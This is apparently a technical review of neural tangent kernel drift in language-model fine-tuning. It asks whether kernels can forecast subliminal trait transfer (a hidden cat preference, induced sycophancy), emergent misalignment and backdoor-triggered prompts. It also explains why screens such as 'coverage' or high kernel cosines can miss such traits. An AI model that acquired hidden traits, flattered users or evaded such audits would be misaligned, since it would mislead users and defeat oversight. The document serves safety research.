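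Some conclusions don't require recomputing the kernel at every step. Tomihari's result about sampled tokens holds throughout training as long as the feature vectors keep pointing in broadly similar directions, even if the kernel changes a lot in other respects. The over-refusal study measured the kernel during safety training and found it fairly stable, so a kernel computed just before that stage would have worked about as well as one recomputed during it. But a kernel computed before the preliminary stage would have been misleading, because that stage changed the kernel by design. A developer who post-trains a model in several stages would therefore need to recompute the kernel at least at the start of each one.

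## How far the kernel moves in training and fine-tuning

The three views disagree first about how much the empirical NTK changes while a model trains. Researchers have measured this change in image networks for years, and recently in language models with about eight billion weights. Some of the results seem to contradict each other, partly because the studies used different measures.

### Four measures of drift

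Let K₀ be the kernel matrix for a set of inputs before training, and Kₜ the matrix for the same inputs at time t. The Frobenius norm ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If y lists the training targets, four common measures are:

Frobenius cosine = ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ · ‖Kₜ‖)

relative norm change = (‖Kₜ‖ − ‖K₀‖) / ‖K₀‖

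element-wise distance = |Kₜ(x, x′) − K₀(x, x′)| / |K₀(x, x′)|, for each pair of inputs

alignment with the target = yᵀ Kₜ y / (‖y‖² · ‖Kₜ‖)

An example with two inputs shows what each measure misses. Suppose each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.1 with the other, so training on one slightly raises the output on the other. In the first column of the table, the whole kernel doubles, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In the second column, the 0.1 becomes −0.1, so training on one input now lowers the output on the other.

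| | Whole kernel doubles | Spillover changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius cosine | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Relative norm change | 100% | 0% |
| Element-wise distance, averaged | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment with the target (1, 1) | stays at 0.774 | falls from 0.774 to 0.633 |

The cosine is unchanged by the doubling, as it should be, but it hardly falls when the spillover reverses, because the large diagonal entries dominate the sum. The norm change is worse for forecasting, since it responds only to the doubling, which is harmless. The average element-wise distance is the same in both cases, so Malladi and colleagues' cut-off of 2 cannot distinguish them. Alignment depends on the chosen target, and for the target (1, −1) the same reversal raises it from 0.633 to 0.774. It measures how well the kernel suits the task encoded in y and does not cover behaviour left out of y.

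### Drift in networks trained from scratch

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked one minus the Frobenius cosine while training ResNet20, an image network, on CIFAR photographs. The kernel changed very quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes over the training data), then drifted slowly and steadily. Their usual training schedule lowered the learning rate partway through, which could have caused the slowdown, so they repeated the run at a constant rate and found the same pattern.

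Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally up to some epoch and then switched to the model linearised at that point. Switching after only three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of the kernel at initialisation. By somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90, out of 200, the linearised model did about as well as the fully trained network. After the first few epochs, linearised training also matched ordinary training at a very low learning rate. This gives some support to the view that fine-tuning is lazy, since a pretrained model is long past its early phase and fine-tuning rates are low. But these networks kept training on the same images, whereas fine-tuning changes the data.

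In 2022, Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea of two phases. They measured drift by the kernel's test error after freezing it at various times and fitting it to all 64,000 training images. The error hardly fell for the first half-epoch. After that, it fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes and was still falling at epoch 32, when the network misclassified under 5% of its training images.

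A straight line on such axes means that each doubling of training time cuts the error by the same proportion. The error therefore falls by the same proportion between epochs 16 and 32 as between epochs 1 and 2, but on ordinary axes this looks like a burst followed by a plateau. Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier data. The disagreement is about whether a distinct fast phase exists, and the kernel did not settle early in either experiment.

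The learning rate affects the final kernel as well as how quickly training reaches it. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained networks at several learning rates until they reached about the same loss. Larger rates produced a final kernel more closely aligned with the target.

The explanation starts from a limit on stable training. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error flips sign and grows. In practice, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to this limit and then oscillate around it. Jiang and colleagues found that alignment improves mainly while the eigenvalue is being forced back down. In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 photographs, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step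 in these periods. Between them, it rose by at most 0.0003 per step and sometimes fell. Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect in a small vision transformer and in language transformers, and proved a version of it for a two-layer linear network.

A higher learning rate therefore changes the path the network takes as well as its speed. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes only the kernel's overall size changes, at least when training is fast enough to reach the limit. Fine-tuning at a low rate may never reach it.

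Increasing a network's width, by contrast, reduces how far the kernel moves. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) measured the relative change in the kernel's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, in dense networks with three or four layers. Beyond a certain width, each doubling reduced the change by about 40%. The paper puts the transition to kernel-like, or lazy, behaviour at about 500 units for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B, an open language model, have 14,336 units, which would put language models deep in the lazy regime if similar thresholds applied to them.

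Nikolaou and colleagues caution that their widths do not carry over directly to transformers. They also used small datasets and a standard initialisation that leads to the kernel limit, which muP avoids. Depth can also affect how far the kernel moves. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, found that the kernel's norm changed little at any depth if gradients shrank as they passed through the untrained network, but that the change was large and increased with depth if gradients grew.

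### Cosines above 0.99 in language models

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports the most extensive measurements on language models. Its method, NTK-Selector, aims to improve a model in a specialised domain with only 1,000 training examples by adding 9,000 from a general collection of 1.8 million. It narrows the collection by comparing the model's internal representations, then scores each remaining candidate by its average kernel value with the domain examples. The method computes these scores once, before the final training, so they need to stay relevant for the whole run.

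To check this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA at rank 16 and compared the kernel after each epoch with the initial one. The table gives the average cosine over three runs.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: financial sentiment | 0.9793 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 |
| Llama-3-8B: medical questions | 0.9991 | 0.9982 | 0.9938 |
| Llama-3-8B: legal inference | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9994 |
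| Llama-3-8B: depression diagnosis | 0.9996 | 0.9989 | 0.9983 |
| Qwen3-8B: financial sentiment | 0.9991 | 0.9982 | 0.9973 |
| Qwen3-8B: medical questions | 0.9992 | 0.9986 | 0.9789 |
| Qwen3-8B: legal inference | 0.9994 | 0.9993 | 0.9991 |
| Qwen3-8B: depression diagnosis | 0.9995 | 0.9977 | 0.9978 |

Full fine-tuning usually moved the kernel further than LoRA did, but still not far. On the financial task, the cosine fell to 0.985 for Qwen and stayed higher for the other three models. Most of that movement happened in the first epoch, much as in the image networks. In one LoRA run with Llama, the cosine dropped to 0.959 after the first epoch and rose to 0.999 after the second. This drop may be noise, but if it is real, comparing only the first and last kernels would not have shown it.

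The runs were probably short. In the main experiments, the researchers trained on 10,000 examples for three epochs in batches of 256, or about 120 steps. Ten epochs would be about 390 steps with the same data and batch size, but only about 40 if the drift runs used just the 1,000 domain examples. The paper lists the learning rate as 0.0005 in one place and 0.0002 in another. The researchers also trained Llama on the financial task for 50 epochs at rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, and the cosine never fell below about 0.998. Training diverged at a rate of 0.02.

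NTK-Selector also works well for choosing data. It raised Llama's average score on eight tasks from 67.9 to 76.6, compared with 68.7 for the domain examples alone and 74.3 when the 9,000 extra examples were random. Qwen's average rose from 73.5 to 78.6 with NTK-Selector, compared with 74.4 for the domain examples alone and 72.9 with random additions. The initial kernel therefore contains useful information about which data will help. However, a score that averages over 1,000 examples can be reliable despite large errors in individual kernel entries, whereas such errors would undermine a forecast of how the model will answer one unusual prompt.

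### The error that remains at 0.99

The same paper proves how far a kernel with a given cosine can depart from the initial one. Split the current kernel into Kₜ = a · K₀ + R, where a is the multiple of K₀ that fits best and R is whatever is left over. The factor a only makes training faster or slower. If the cosine is s, the relative size of the leftover part is:

‖R‖ / (a · ‖K₀‖) = √(1 − s²) / s

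Even a cosine of 0.99 permits an error of 14% of the kernel's norm. The permitted error is 4.5% at a cosine of 0.999 and 30% at 0.959.

For a particular behaviour, the error could be much larger than 14%, because the kernel's norm comes mostly from its largest eigenvalues. If the model would learn some pattern through an eigenvalue of the initial kernel that is only 5% of the norm, an error of 14% of the norm could be nearly three times as large as the effect being predicted. The theorem also bounds the error at each moment but not its sum over a run, so small errors in the same direction could accumulate.

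The researchers did one test of a fixed kernel's predictions, which was to compare kernel regression with the fine-tuned Llama.

| | Before fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial tasks | 72.5% | 71.6% | 77.3% |
| Legal tasks | 58.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| Depression diagnosis | 78.8% | 88.4% | 85.1% |

They count all three as successes by Malladi and colleagues' 90% criterion. On the financial tasks, though, the kernel did slightly worse than the model had before fine-tuning, so it captured none of the gain. The comparison is rough because the kernel chose between fixed labels, while the language model wrote out its reasoning first. Even so, the kernel's forecast on financial sentiment was inaccurate although the measured cosine was 0.999 for most of training.

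It is also unclear which kernel the cosines describe. To save computation, NTK-Selector takes the gradient of the sum of the logits for every token in the vocabulary. This is a strange quantity to follow, because raising all the logits by the same amount changes the sum but not the model's probabilities. The researchers found that the shortcut ranks pairs of inputs in nearly the same order as the standard kernel, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. That justifies using it to select data, but it is less clear that the two kernels would drift by the same amount.

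### Ten inputs in a thousand

The average can also be high despite a complete change in a few inputs. The following example is invented and does not come from any of the papers.

Take 1,000 inputs and suppose that every entry of the initial kernel is 1, so training on any input affects all of them equally. During fine-tuning, ten of the inputs lose all connection to the other 990, while every other entry stays at 1. The ten might be prompts that contain a backdoor trigger. Then:

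⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ = 990² + 10² = 980,200

‖K₀‖ = 1,000 and ‖Kₜ‖ = √980,200 ≈ 990.05

cosine = 980,200 / (1,000 × 990.05) ≈ 0.990

Suppose the developer now trains the model on the 990 ordinary prompts to make it safer. A forecast based on the initial kernel would have the model improving as much on the ten triggered prompts as on the rest, but its behaviour on those ten would not change at all. In general, if a small fraction p of the inputs is cut off in this way, the cosine is about 1 − p, so it can be as high as 0.999 even when one prompt in a thousand is cut off.

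The measured cosines rule out some cases of this kind. The comparison of fine-tuning methods used a fixed set of 100 financial examples, and if 100 inputs were equally connected, cutting one off from the others would lower the cosine to 0.990. But real inputs have gradients of different lengths, and when an input's gradients are short, changing its connections has little effect on the cosine. A set of 100 financial examples is also unlikely to include a prompt that would trigger a hidden behaviour.

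A high cosine can also hide the loss of all the original differences between pairs of inputs. Suppose each kernel entry has a shared part of 1 and a part that varies between pairs, with a typical size of 0.1. If training replaces all the varying parts with unrelated ones, the cosine is 1/1.01, or 0.990 again. Language models may well have a large shared part, since Tomihari found that their final feature vectors point in broadly similar directions across quite different prompts. Subtracting the average entry from both matrices before taking the cosine would largely remove this problem.

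This may be why the cosine responds so little to training. It stayed near 0.998 when the learning rate went up tenfold and the run lasted 50 epochs. Either LoRA fine-tuning barely changes the kernel, or the measure mostly reflects something that no fine-tuning run would change.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured how far reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed the kernel on 256 samples, using the gradients of the feed-forward layers, and measured its element-wise distance from the original model's kernel. The distances clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning but were much larger and more spread out after SFT.

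This seems to conflict with the NTK-Selector measurements, which were also made during SFT and found almost no drift, but the two papers could both be right if SFT mainly makes the kernel larger. A kernel that doubles in size has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, yet an element-wise distance of 1 for every pair. A histogram of element-wise distances does not show whether the whole kernel grew or its entries changed relative to one another, and only the relative changes do much harm to a forecast.

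Nguyen and colleagues also put the final weights of six publicly released models into the corresponding linearised models and compared the predictions of each pair. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these predictions, which is zero when both models give every token the same probability. DAPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning method.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning | KL divergence |
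|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on mixed data | 12.73 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 0.06 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on code | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO on mathematics | 0.052 |

The two runs from Qwen3-8B-Base are the most informative because they began at the same weights, so the starting point cannot explain why the linearised model was useless after SFT but very close after GRPO. The large SFT values also show that fine-tuning a current language model can leave the linear region entirely, which the few-shot experiments with RoBERTa could not have shown.

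The low values for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because the table doesn't show how far each model moved from its starting point. If GRPO changed the model's predictions by a divergence of only about 0.05, predicting no change would have done just as well as the linearised model. A fair test would measure the share of the change that the linearised model recovers, as Malladi and colleagues did for accuracy.

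### Run length, learning rate or data

In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the MATH dataset, using a learning rate of 0.000001 and a batch size of 256. A standard run lasted 512 steps. They give no learning rate, dataset or run length for the SFT model in the kernel comparison, and they ran each configuration only once, so the comparison can't show whether the training method causes the difference.

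The learning rate is an obvious suspect. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in one step. If the GRPO run used Adam, as is usual, no weight could have moved by much more than 0.0005 in 512 steps. An SFT run of the same length at 0.00001, a common choice, could have moved ten times as far. (The rates in the NTK-Selector runs were higher still, but LoRA trains different weights, so the numbers are not comparable.)

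The length of training also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues extended GRPO on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048 at the same learning rate, the linearised model began to fail. Over the same period, the trained model solved more and more of the problems that the original model had never solved, and got worse at some easy ones. The approximation was therefore getting worse just as the model was learning to do something new, which is a problem for forecasting new behaviour with a fixed kernel.

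In the 50-epoch Llama runs, however, varying both length and learning rate had very little effect on the cosine. These runs covered one narrow task with LoRA, and the cosine may be too insensitive to settle the question.

A third possible explanation is the text that the model trains on. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, which consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability. For these tokens, ℓ′ is small, and so is the resulting change in the gradients. SFT often uses text written by a person or another model, which includes some tokens that the model being trained would hardly ever generate. If the text is the cause, SFT on a model's own correct answers should leave the kernel almost as stable as reinforcement learning does, even with the learning rate and number of steps held equal. I expect the text to explain a good part of the gap,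 but the published comparisons do not separate its effect from the other two explanations.

### A measurement that would settle it

One experiment could answer most of these questions. It would compare SFT on other people's text, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and RLVR, all starting from the same weights. Each method would use the same two or three learning rates, with checkpoints at the same steps.

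At every checkpoint, the researchers would compute the kernel between the training examples X and a separate set of prompts chosen for safety, such as harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and prompts with a planted trigger. The output could be the log-probability of a refusal, which avoids the problem with adding up all the logits. Each prompt x would then get its own score:

row cosine of x = K₀(x, X) · Kₜ(x, X) / (‖K₀(x, X)‖ · ‖Kₜ(x, X)‖)

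The lowest scores matter more than the average. In the invented example, with all 1,000 inputs as X, the row cosine is 0.995 for each of the 990 ordinary inputs and 0.1 for each of the ten that lost their connection.

This would not take much compute. NTK-Selector needed about six minutes on a single A100 graphics processor to compute gradients for 1,000 examples with an eight-billion-weight model, although full fine-tuning would need larger gradients than LoRA. The last step would be to forecast each prompt's final output from the initial kernel and compare the error with that of assuming the model will not change. A fixed kernel is good enough for a given kind of run if its error is clearly lower on the prompts with the lowest row cosines.

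## Whether kernel calculations predict hidden traits and misalignment

How far the kernel moves matters for safety only if kernel calculations can predict behaviour. Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment are hard tests of this, because in both, fine-tuning changes a model's answers to prompts that seem unrelated to the training data. Researchers have a fairly detailed kernel theory of subliminal learning in small networks and have tested parts of it on language models. The evidence for a kernel account of emergent misalignment is much less direct.

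### Traits passed on through meaningless outputs

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A teacher with a hidden preference for cats wrote number sequences, and the student trained on them. The student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of responses, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, whose teacher had no such preference, did so in 2.9%.

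The theory deals with a simpler case that Cloud and colleagues introduced. A small network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, plus some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's *extra* outputs on random noise. The student can then classify digits, even though it never saw a digit or a label in training. The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues measured. Guessing would score about 10%.

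| Student | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, trains only the shared layers | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, trains only the extra output layer | 8.4% |

The last two rows show that the ability passes through the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share.

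### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that, to first order, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small gradient step on any teacher output moves the student's weights either towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction. Madl (2026) restates this theorem in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

For squared loss, the reason takes three lines. Let Δθ_T be the change in the teacher's weights during its own training, h(u) the extra outputs at a noise input u, J the matrix of their gradients at the shared starting weights, and d₀ the direction of the student's first update:

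h_teacher(u) − h_student(u) ≈ J · Δθ_T

d₀ = Jᵀ · (h_teacher(u) − h_student(u)) ≈ Jᵀ · J · Δθ_T

d₀ · Δθ_T ≈ ‖J · Δθ_T‖² ≥ 0

The last line is a squared length, so it cannot be negative for any input u. This holds whatever the training data contains, which helps explain why removing every mention of a trait from the data may not prevent the trait.

The first line of the argument assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point. If the student starts elsewhere, the gap between the two models' outputs also includes the difference between their starting points, and Δθ_T no longer describes the gap. The first line also assumes that the teacher's outputs changed almost linearly with its weights. Li and colleagues point out that Cloud and colleagues analysed a teacher that takes only one training step, which is far from how models are trained in practice.

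Another limitation of the theorem is that it describes weights, not behaviour. A student can move slightly towards its teacher in weight space without getting any better at recognising a particular digit.

### A kernel between two kinds of output

Li and colleagues follow the effect through to the digit outputs. They start from Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single training step, but use a kernel that connects two different kinds of output. Write J_z(x) for the gradients of the digit outputs at an image x, and J_h(u) for the gradients of the extra outputs at the noise input u. The cross-task kernel is:

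M = J_z(x) · J_h(u)ᵀ

M gives the effect of training the extra outputs at u on the digit outputs at x. Its transpose, Mᵀ, gives the effect of training the digit outputs at x on the extra outputs at u.

Suppose the teacher takes a single step on the image x, with learning rate η_T, and let g be the derivative of its loss with respect to the digit outputs. The student then takes a step on u with learning rate η:

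change in the teacher's extra outputs at u ≈ −η_T · Mᵀ · g

change in the student's digit outputs at x ≈ −η · η_T · M · Mᵀ · g

change in the student's digit loss at x ≈ −η · η_T · ‖Mᵀ · g‖² ≤ 0

The matrix M · Mᵀ is positive semidefinite, so vᵀ · M · Mᵀ · v is at least zero for every vector v. The student's loss on the digit image therefore falls or stays the same, even though the student was never trained on it.

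Suppose there is one output of each kind, so M is a single number, and its value is −0.3. When the teacher learns to raise its digit output, its extra output falls. The student's M is also −0.3, so copying that fall raises the student's digit output. The product of the two values, −0.3 × −0.3 = 0.09, is positive. A student with different starting weights might have an M of 0.2. The product would then be −0.06, and copying the teacher would lower the student's digit output.

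This guarantee rules out harm but does not ensure success, because nothing transfers if Mᵀ · g is zero. Li and colleagues use this to explain two other findings. Digit accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs went from one to ten, which they explain by M having a low rank and carrying little information when there are very few extra outputs. Random noise also worked better than real digit images, which they attribute to noise exciting more of the network's directions.

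### The guarantee over many steps

A real teacher takes many steps on many images, and its gradients change as it trains. Li and colleagues divide the student's change at x into three parts:

- **Same image.** This part comes from the teacher's steps on x itself, calculated with the student's current gradients. It keeps the form M · Mᵀ.
- **Drift.** This part corrects for the difference between the teacher's gradients at each of those steps and the student's current gradients.
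- **Other images.** This part comes from all the teacher's steps on images other than x.

The guarantee holds only for the same-image part. Li and colleagues argue that the drift and the contributions from other images behave like zero-mean noise, so the same-image part dominates over many steps. They do not prove this, and it may well be false. Feature learning changes gradients systematically, so the drift need not average to zero. The teacher's steps on other images of the same digit should also help the student consistently, so their contribution should not average to zero either.

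A perfectly fixed kernel would remove the drift, but the other images would still contribute. So even if both teacher and student trained in the lazy regime, the theory would not guarantee the direction of the effect on any one prompt. Calculating the effect in that regime would require the kernel and the whole training set.

In the digit network, the student's steps did behave as Li and colleagues expected. Each step's effect on the digit task was noisy but consistently helpful when the starting weights were shared, and close to zero when they were not.

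Their evidence from language models is less convincing because they did not measure the kernel there. Instead, they tested the qualitative prediction that inputs that excite more of the network should transfer more of the trait. The cat preference reached 90.8% when the teacher wrote random numbers, 63.1% when it wrote gibberish and 34.3% when it answered medical questions. The medical result fits the prediction. But gibberish is arguably more varied than number sequences, so on this theory it should have transferred the preference most strongly.

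### Coverage as a screen

A developer would also want to know before training how much of a trait will transfer. Madl proposes a score for this called coverage, which is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement:

coverage = d₀ · Δθ_T / (‖d₀‖ · ‖Δθ_T‖)

It can be calculated from the shared starting weights, the trained teacher and the training data, without training the student. It gives a magnitude, whereas Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives only a sign. It is related to the kernel because d₀ ≈ F · Δθ_T, where F, the average of JᵀJ over the training inputs, is built from the same gradients as the NTK (JJᵀ). The NTK's entries correspond to pairs of inputs, while F's correspond to pairs of weights.

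Madl tested coverage on the digit network with 54 kinds of noise. Coverage ranked them in nearly the same order as the student's final accuracy did, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95. It also separated the kinds of noise that transferred the ability from those that did not, with an AUROC (the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one) of 0.997. The size of the first update was a much worse predictor, with a correlation of −0.36, so the direction of the update is what matters.

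Madl also made predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the average error was 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Madl had expected one kind, noise with only fine detail, to transfer very little, but the accuracy predicted from coverage was 0.815, and the student reached 0.825. Coverage in this case was only 0.056, so a first update can be almost at right angles to the teacher's displacement and still lead to a lot of transfer.

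The linear approximation became less accurate as the teacher trained for longer and its displacement grew. The cosine between the actual first update and F · Δθ_T fell from 0.98 to 0.87. This error doesn't change the coverage score, which uses the actual update; the approximation is needed only to explain why the score works. Most of the error also lay in directions other than the teacher's displacement, along which the update stayed within about 1% of the linear prediction.

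Coverage was already a weaker guide in a small vision transformer, where its correlation with transfer was 0.45.

### Token traits in pretrained models

The first trait Madl studied in language models was simply a raised probability for one token, such as "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one on random text. Even so, the student's probability for the trait token on neutral prompts rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M, and to about 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

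In this experiment, the trait transferred even without a shared initialisation. Madl repeated the experiment with a student built on a separately trained version of Pythia. Coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the student acquired at least as much of the trait as before in all eight comparisons. A student built on RedPajama-INCITE-3B, which differs in training data and size, also acquired the trait in full. Treating low coverage as a sign of safety would therefore have been wrong in every case.

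The student picks up the trait because of the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. Related tokens have similar rows, so when the student learns to give "six" and "eight" a higher probability, the probability of "seven" rises too. Separately pretrained models have similar patterns of related tokens, so the starting weights hardly matter. When Madl edited the trait token's row to remove its overlap with related tokens, the token's probability fell below 0.001. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

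This also undermines one of Li and colleagues' arguments, which treats the rows of a language model's output matrix as random. A matrix with random rows would pass on every direction about equally, but one whose rows overlap in a structured way passes on some directions more strongly than others.

Coverage still correlated with transfer across 50 traits in Pythia-1B (AUROC 0.94), but it did no better than chance in Qwen3.5-0.8B (AUROC 0.49). The correlation in Pythia appears not to be causal, since changing the base model lowered coverage without lowering transfer. Coverage was more useful for predicting which trait a student would inherit. When Madl compared a student's first update with the displacements of six teachers, the closest match identified the right trait all six times.

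Testing the finished model works much better for traits of this kind. A scan for tokens with unusually high probability relative to students whose teachers had no trait reached an AUROC of 0.999 on Pythia and 0.996 on Qwen.

### Sycophancy as a conditional trait

A higher probability for one token is very different from the behaviours that worry safety researchers, so Madl also trained a teacher, based on Gemma-3-1B, to agree with any factual claim a user made but otherwise answer normally. Madl measured transfer as the rise in agreement with false claims minus the rise in agreement with true ones, so that a general tendency to say yes would not count.

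The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, although its training left out the words that directly express agreement or correction. It acquired this trait mainly through its inner layers. Training only the inner layers gave a student 66% of the effect, while training only the output matrix gave at most 21%. Since coverage worked in the inner layers of the digit network, one might expect it to work here too.

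Coverage gave only a weak signal. It was about 0.06, far above the value for a random direction, but it barely changed between sets of training data and did not rank the sets by how much sycophancy they transferred. The scan for unusual tokens also found no single token responsible for the behaviour. These results come from only about 20 held-out facts, although Madl found the same general pattern in a second model family.

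### Feature learning or a different route

A poor result for coverage is not necessarily evidence against kernels. For example, coverage tests for movement towards the teacher's weights, but the token trait can arise without it.

Madl tested this explanation by having the student learn the token trait from a frozen random output layer added to the same pretrained model, while keeping the rest of the training the same. For all 16 random layers tested, a student that shared the teacher's base model acquired more of the trait than one with a different base. Coverage also ranked the 16 cases to some extent, with a correlation of 0.53. The effect was small, with average probabilities of 0.048 for the shared base and 0.016 for the different one, so its direction supports the explanation more than its size does. But because the optimiser and the teacher's displacement had not changed, feature learning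 during fine-tuning is unlikely to be the main reason coverage failed.

Madl also suggests that the failure reflects a mismatch between lazy and rich training, because feature learning gives separately trained models their similar output matrices. That is probably true, but this feature learning happens in pretraining, so a kernel computed at the pretrained weights would already include it. In the kernel that Tomihari split into two parts, one part contains the output matrix on both sides, so tokens with similar rows tend to have large kernel values with each other. A forecast from the student's own kernel could therefore predict that "seven" will rise with "six" and "eight", whatever weights the teacher started from.

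Madl did not test such a forecast. The nearest test used a simple score for how much a token's row overlaps with the rows of related tokens. The score failed to predict which of 50 traits would transfer, with an AUROC of 0.58 on Pythia and 0.41 on Qwen. A full kernel might do better because it would also account for the inner layers and the probabilities the student has to match.

Sycophancy is a more likely example of a failure caused by feature learning. In Gemma, the part of the student's first update that the linear approximation did not predict was 95% as long as the update itself. The cosine between the actual and predicted updates was therefore about 0.3, whereas the lowest cosine in the digit network was 0.87. The teacher had evidently moved well outside the region where its outputs are linear in the weights.

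However, this does not show that the missing nonlinear part carries the sycophancy. Madl compared ten sets of training conditions and found that neither the linear part nor the remainder reliably predicted which sets transferred more of the trait. Ten related sets are too few to rule out either part as a predictor.

The same experiment also gave ambiguous evidence of feature learning. The cosine between the student's movement and the teacher's rose from about 0.04 to 0.11 during training, but a linearised student would show much the same rise because it learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Removing the component along the teacher's displacement also left 80% to 88% of the sycophancy in place. Even in a linear model, many different weight changes can produce the same outputs, so a score based on one direction in weight space can miss most of what affects them. A kernel avoids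 this problem because it predicts outputs directly.

### Predicting emergent misalignment from earlier activations

If the features that matter for emergent misalignment exist before narrow fine-tuning, they should predict which prompts will get misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code. Other language models then scored the answers to each test prompt from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

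Zhang and colleagues projected each prompt's activations from before narrow fine-tuning onto 150 random directions, then fitted a linear regression to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that the regression explained on held-out prompts. They used activations from the instruct model they later fine-tuned and from its pretrained predecessor, which had not yet learned to follow instructions.

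| Training data and test prompts | Pretrained, last token | Pretrained, all tokens | Instruct, last token | Instruct, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, general questions | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Financial advice, harmfulness questions | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Insecure code, harmfulness questions | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The relationship is real but far from precise. The typical error was 16 to 21 points out of 100, compared with 24 to 27 for a regression that predicts the same score for every prompt.

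The regression gives little support to the idea that features stay fixed. It requires harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can predict the scores of new prompts but cannot forecast a run that has not happened. It can also work when features change, as long as prompts that looked alike before fine-tuning end up with similar scores. It could do quite well from the topic alone, because a misaligned model has more opportunity to do harm when answering a question about weapons than one about recipes.

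The pretrained model's activations predicted the scores about as well as the instruct model's did, which also suggests that the predictions rely on some general property of the prompts. A useful control would be to predict the scores from the prompt text alone, using an unrelated model.

A separate experiment comes closer to how a kernel works. For each test prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of its activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning. The more overlap a prompt had, the more its activations later shifted like those of the training prompts. At the middle layer, using the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer, overlap explained only 26%.

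This is roughly what a kernel would predict, since training on one input should have similar effects on inputs with similar features. But the finding concerns changes in activations, and Zhang and colleagues did not use the overlap to predict which answers would become harmful. They tested only LoRA, and their activation experiments covered only one model family.

They also argue that a model's state before fine-tuning cannot alone determine the outcome, because different narrow datasets produce different patterns of misalignment in the same model. That is true, but a kernel forecast would also use the training data.

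The learning rate schedule made little difference to alignment. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on financial advice under several quite different schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data as well but stayed better aligned. With 200 or more test prompts, the largest advantage they found was 2 to 4 points on the harmlessness score. In a model with a fixed kernel, the result depends on the total amount of training and not on how the learning rate varies, as long as the steps are small. The experiment is consistent with this, but a network that learns features could also reach similar results under different schedules.

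### Alignment drift under SFT and RLVR

Most fine-tuning has an ordinary aim, such as improving a model's mathematics or code. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such training disturbs a model's existing alignment. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and on code, using full SFT or RLVR, then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each of the 60 results in the table is the change in one score for one model, averaged over the two tasks.

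| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Results that clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
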